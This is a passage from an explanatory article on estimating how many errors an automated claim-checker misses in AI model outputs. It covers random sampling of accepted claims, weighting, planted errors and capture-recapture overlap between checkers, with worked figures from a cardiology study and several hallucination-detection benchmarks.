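Five of the 100 reviewed claims were false, but 5% is too high an estimate because disputed claims were overrepresented among them. Weighting the disputed and undisputed claims by their shares of the 300 gives (11/300) × 27.3% + (289/300) × 2.2%, or 3.2%. At that rate, the checker would have missed about 452 errors among the 14,274 claims it accepted. The reviewers had confirmed 284 flags, so recall was about 284/(284 + 452), or 39%.

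The 95% interval for the 3.2% runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, which corresponds to between 95 and 963 missed errors and a recall between 75% and 23%. The interval is wide because the internist found so few errors. Each of the two errors among the 89 claims represents about 155 missed errors in the full set. Finding one more would have lowered the estimated recall to 32%, and finding one fewer would have raised it to 49%.

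The 39% also combines two standards for what counts as an error. The researchers counted a flagged claim as an error if it contradicted the guideline, while the internist judged accepted claims only for clinical correctness. A medically defensible claim that departs slightly from the guideline could count as an error if flagged but not if accepted, which would inflate recall. The difference may be small, since all five errors the internist found departed from the guideline. Two of them gave the same wrong threshold for an abnormally fast atrial rhythm, 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The sample also left out claims the checker had called unverifiable, some of which may be false.

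Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than among flagged claims, because nearly all accepted claims are true. In the cardiology study, wrongly rejecting one true claim among the 89 would have added 155 errors to the estimate. A second reviewer should therefore check every error found in the sample.

### How many claims to review

If the number of confirmed flags is fixed, the standard error of the recall estimate is roughly

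r(1 − r) / √c

where c is the number of missed errors in the sample. Estimating a recall of 39% to within ten percentage points takes about 22 missed errors. At a miss rate of 3.2%, reviewers would need to check about 690 accepted claims to find that many, which takes 57 hours at five minutes each. At a miss rate of 0.3%, they would need more than 7,000.

Even when a random sample of m claims contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/m. If the internist had found no errors in a random sample of 100 claims, up to 3% of the accepted claims could still have been false, and recall could have been as low as 40%.

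Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used language models to scan records of AI agents at work for signs that a test was faulty. By the 3/m rule, 60 records in which reviewers found no flaw would rule out a flaw rate of 5%. The researchers assume that reviewers notice only 80% of flaws, so they raise the number of records needed to about 75.

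To estimate recall, they recommend collecting about 100 confirmed flaws, which means reading about 1,000 randomly chosen records if one in ten has a flaw. They tried to save work by reviewing similar numbers of flagged and unflagged records, but still found fewer flaws than they wanted. For one kind of flaw, the GPT-5.4 scanner's estimated recall was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, could compare such estimates with the truth. They studied a program that searches health records for signs that breast cancer has returned. Four of the researchers had already reviewed every patient's record, so the team knew the program's true recall. They then simulated reviewing only the flagged patients and a random sample of the rest 500 times.

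For cancers that returned within three years, the true recall was 63%. With 125 unflagged patients in the sample, 95% of the estimates fell between 45% and 87%. For returns within five years, which were about twice as common, the true recall was 68%, and samples of 175 gave estimates between 56% and 85%.

### Weighting the reviewed claims

Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. In the first phase, the checker flags or accepts every claim. In the second, reviewers verify a known fraction of each group, often all the flagged claims and a small share of the accepted ones. Each reviewed claim gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers check one in 50 accepted claims, each error they find among them counts as 50 errors.

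Leaving out the weights inflates recall, as in the earlier example of a medical test that seemed to detect 98% of cases. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, unweighted estimates were on average 13 percentage points too high.

Weighting can also correct a review that wasn't planned as a random sample, but only under the further assumption that the checked cases are representative of the unchecked cases with the same test result. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, use data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Doctors checked the result with an invasive test in 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan, but in only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. They found disease in 195 of the 427 and 5 of the 44, so the scan seems to detect 195 of 200 cases, or 97.5%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 650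 detected and 144 missed cases, for an estimated recall of 82%.

This correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had the invasive test were as likely to be ill as those who did not. But doctors may have tested the patients who looked sickest. When Arifin and Yusof used a model in which the choice of whom to test could depend on the disease itself, the estimate fell to 71%. An evaluator who reviews a random sample of accepted claims does not need this assumption.

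The draw can favour suspicious claims. This finds more errors, as the 11 disputed cardiology claims showed, and the weights remove the distortion. But the gain in precision can be small. In the simulations by Tang and colleagues, shifting reviews towards riskier patients cut the estimates' typical error by only about 4%, even when the risk score was a good guide. It gave no consistent improvement on the real records. The cardiology data suggest one reason. The undisputed claims account for about 310 of the 452 estimated missed errors, and that part of the estimate is based on just two errors.

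### Planting errors

Evaluators can plant errors instead of searching for rare natural ones. They change some true claims in a text into false ones, record the changes, and count how many of the false claims the checker flags. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which builds a benchmark this way, explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary between models and cost a lot to annotate. A hundred independent planted errors are enough to measure recall on planted errors to within about ten percentage points.

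Three studies show how much the results vary:

- Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert wrong names, dates and numbers.
- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, put mathematical mistakes, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments into research papers from eight fields.
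- Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put contradictions into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

| Study | Checker | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | 80.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in a paper-reviewing program | 71.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the same program | 33.0% |
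| Alharbi | two older open models, asked to review the paper | 12.1% |
| Alharbi | the same models, told to cross-check claims | 22.2% |

The 12.1% is low partly because the models were writing peer reviews and nobody had asked them to look for errors. Adding one sentence of instructions nearly doubled the share they found. An evaluator should therefore plant errors and test them with the same checker and instructions used in the comparison.

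Measured recall also depends on which kinds of errors are planted. Under the ordinary instructions, neither of Alharbi's models caught any reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" where the tables show an improvement. One of them, Pixtral-Large, caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, so a test with more of those would have given it a much higher recall. Planted errors that nobody could detect also make a checker look worse than it is. Alharbi confirmed that a reader could detect each error from the paper, and criticises earlier studies for rarely doing so.

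Whether planted errors resemble natural ones is harder to establish. Someone who changes Leeds to Cardiff in one sentence about Marwick may leave "the Leeds firm" in the next, and the contradiction exposes the error. A model's own mistake usually fits the rest of its answer, and another model may rate it just as plausible. Obeso and colleagues warn that their 80.6% may be too high because facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than natural hallucinations. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, also treats natural and synthetic errors as different tests whose scores are not directly comparable.

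*GridAnchor* (2026) tested detectors on both planted errors and natural hallucinations in messages between AI agents running an energy system. It scored each detector by combining precision and recall across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. The two best detectors scored 0.846 and 0.837 on planted errors and their knock-on effects, but 0.457 and 0.489 when natural hallucinations also counted as errors. The scores fell even though the share of messages with errors rose from 3.7% to 9.1%, which on its own would tend to raise them.

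*HalluPeer* offers some evidence on the other side. Its detector was trained only on planted errors, yet it caught every hallucination that annotators had found in real peer reviews. However, most of its flags in those reviews were false alarms, and a detector that flags so much will catch many errors of any kind.

Evaluators can make planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes that reviewers have confirmed. In cardiology, that would mean changing a threshold from 170 to 175 instead of inventing a drug. Evaluators should also plant errors in each model's own answers, since wording affects what a checker catches. But if both models' answers receive the same planted errors, the test cannot detect differences in the checker's recall caused by the models making different kinds of mistakes. Weighting the results by each model's usual mix of errors only partly helps, because that mix is estimated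 from flagged claims and underrepresents the kinds of errors the checker misses.

An evaluator can estimate the total number of errors by dividing the number of confirmed errors among the flagged claims by the checker's estimated recall. This fails when the checker raises no flags, because the estimate is then zero for any recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a checker in a commercial system that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. Only a review of the cases the checker accepted could have revealed the problem.

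### Overlap between checkers

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program.

For claims, two checkers read the same text, and reviewers verify all their flags. Suppose the first checker has n₁ confirmed errors, the second has n₂, and m errors appear on both lists. The second checker caught m of the n₁ errors that the first one found. If it catches the same share of all N errors in the text, then m/n₁ = n₂/N, which gives

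N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one checker found 60 errors, the other found 40, and 24 were the same, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. Together they found 76, so about 24 remain unflagged. Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the checkers' counts and m is the number of errors both found, is less biased when the counts are small.

The lists must contain only confirmed errors. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that false entries inflate the estimate because they lengthen a list but rarely add to the overlap. Suppose the two checkers also raised 140 and 60 false alarms, all on different claims. Using the raw flags would give an estimate of 200 × 100 / 24, or about 830 errors.

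Verification does not solve the larger problem that checkers tend to find the same errors easy. Suppose a text has 50 easy errors, of which each checker catches 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each catches 20%. Each checker finds 50 errors. Even if they work independently within each group, about 32 easy and 2 hard errors will be on both lists. The estimate is then 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors, when the text contains 100. Together the checkers find 66, so the evaluator would expect about 8 undetected errors when there are 34.

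The study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be, because the researchers planted the errors and knew where every one was. Six models in the same reviewing program each caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, fewer than 1% of the errors would have been missed by all six, but 16.7% were. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item. Statistically, the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges.

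The cardiology study has a similar pattern. Its four search configurations read the same answers within each run, and reviewers confirmed 59 distinct errors among their flags. The table compares how many configurations flagged each error with what would happen if all four had equal recall and worked independently:

| Configurations that flagged the error | Errors observed | Expected if independent |
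|---|---|---|
| One | 13 | 3 |
| Two | 8 | 14 |
| Three | 7 | 25 |
| All four | 31 | 17 |

The observed counts do not fit even the best independent model for these totals, which implies that the four configurations together missed less than one error. Many errors were easy enough for every configuration to catch, and 13 were so hard that only one caught them, so there were probably others that none flagged. Chao's estimator, which ecologists use when some animals are harder to catch than others, puts the total number of errors at 67 or more.

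Even that estimate could be far too low. All four configurations used GPT-4.1-mini with the same instructions and differed only in the guideline passages it received. If GPT-4.1-mini misread a kind of claim regardless of the passage, the overlap between configurations would not reveal it. The 452 missed errors from the random sample do not show how many errors all four missed, because that figure counts every repeat of a claim, and another configuration or run may have flagged some of the same errors.

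Masimov and colleagues also report that a single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The first range is close to the 39% recall from the random sample only by coincidence. GPT-5.4 wrote new answers for each run, so a run could miss an error because the checker overlooked it or because GPT-5.4 never wrote it. The figures therefore do not show that checking the same answer three times would nearly double recall, and the three runs cannot be used as three captures.

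Using checkers from different developers, or a program and a person, should reduce the number of errors that both miss, but may not eliminate them. *The Detectability Gap* found that two quite different detection signals both work less well when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time than when its wrong answers vary. The size of the effect depended on the model, so an estimate based on overlap between checkers could understate one model's errors more than another's.

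The estimate can also be much too high, for example when one checker only looks up references and the other only checks numbers, so their lists hardly overlap. Overlap is therefore more useful as a warning of low recall than as a way to count the unflagged errors. If a second checker finds many errors that the first one missed, the first has low recall, but a large overlap does not prove that its recall is high.

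### Upper limits from known misses

Each error found among the accepted claims lowers the upper bound on recall, even without a random sample. If reviewers confirmed V flags and the same text has M known missed errors, recall is at most V/(V + M). A second checker, a user's complaint or a published correction can reveal these missed errors.

The three-run figures from the cardiology study are best read as upper limits on recall. One configuration flagged 42 of the 59 known errors, so its recall over the three runs was at most 71%. Any errors that all four configurations missed would lower it further.

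The limit of 78% on the share of fouls that basketball referees called, from Guan and Zhou, is the same bound, 591/(591 + 170). If the league listed only a share k of the missed fouls, the figure becomes

591 / (591 + 170/k)

which is 74% when k is 80%, 58% when it is 40% and 51% when it is 30%. The bound requires the league to have reviewed every call. Guan and Zhou checked this against the play-by-play records and found all 1,021 relevant foul calls in the league's reports.

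An upper limit on recall can show that a checker is poor, but not that it is good. It is also of little use for defending a ranking, because that requires a lower limit on recall for the model that looks better. Getting a useful lower limit means sampling the claims the checker accepted.

### The same sample from each model

For a model comparison, the worthwhile check that takes the least work is to draw the same number of accepted claims at random from each model and review them alongside the flagged claims. Reviewers should apply one standard to every claim, without knowing which model wrote it or whether the checker flagged it. The evaluator should keep each model's estimates separate. Fiedler found that a correction shared between models can bias a comparison, and a recall estimate pooled across models would hide the difference the evaluator is looking for.

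In the earlier example, models A and B each made 10,000 claims, and reviewers confirmed 200 errors for A and 100 for B. B has fewer total errors unless the checker missed at least 100 more errors in B's text than in A's. If reviewers sample 100 accepted claims from each model, each error they find represents nearly 100 missed ones. Samples this small can expose a serious failure, such as eight errors for B and one for A, but a difference of just one error represents a gap about as large as the one in confirmed errors.

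Reviewing 500 accepted claims from each model takes about 83 hours at five minutes per claim, twice as long as verifying the flags. If reviewers find 10 errors in A's sample and 5 in B's, the checker missed an estimated 390 errors in A's text and 200 in B's. Allowing for chance, it could have missed up to about 50 more errors in B's text than in A's, but that is too few to reverse the ranking.

Someone deciding whether to use a model at all needs more than a ranking. In the cardiology study, the system rewrote the claims that the checker had rejected, and Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, still contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors in claims the checker was still rejecting. If the rewriting left the accepted claims alone, the 452 missed errors would be about one for every four answers, with a plausible range from one for every 20 to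 one for every two.

When a model gives medical advice, or a developer claims that a model is safe, missed errors matter more than the ranking. The evaluator then needs a lower limit on recall and an upper limit on the remaining errors, both estimated from a large enough random sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted claim in 1,000 is false, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 accepted claims and find no errors.
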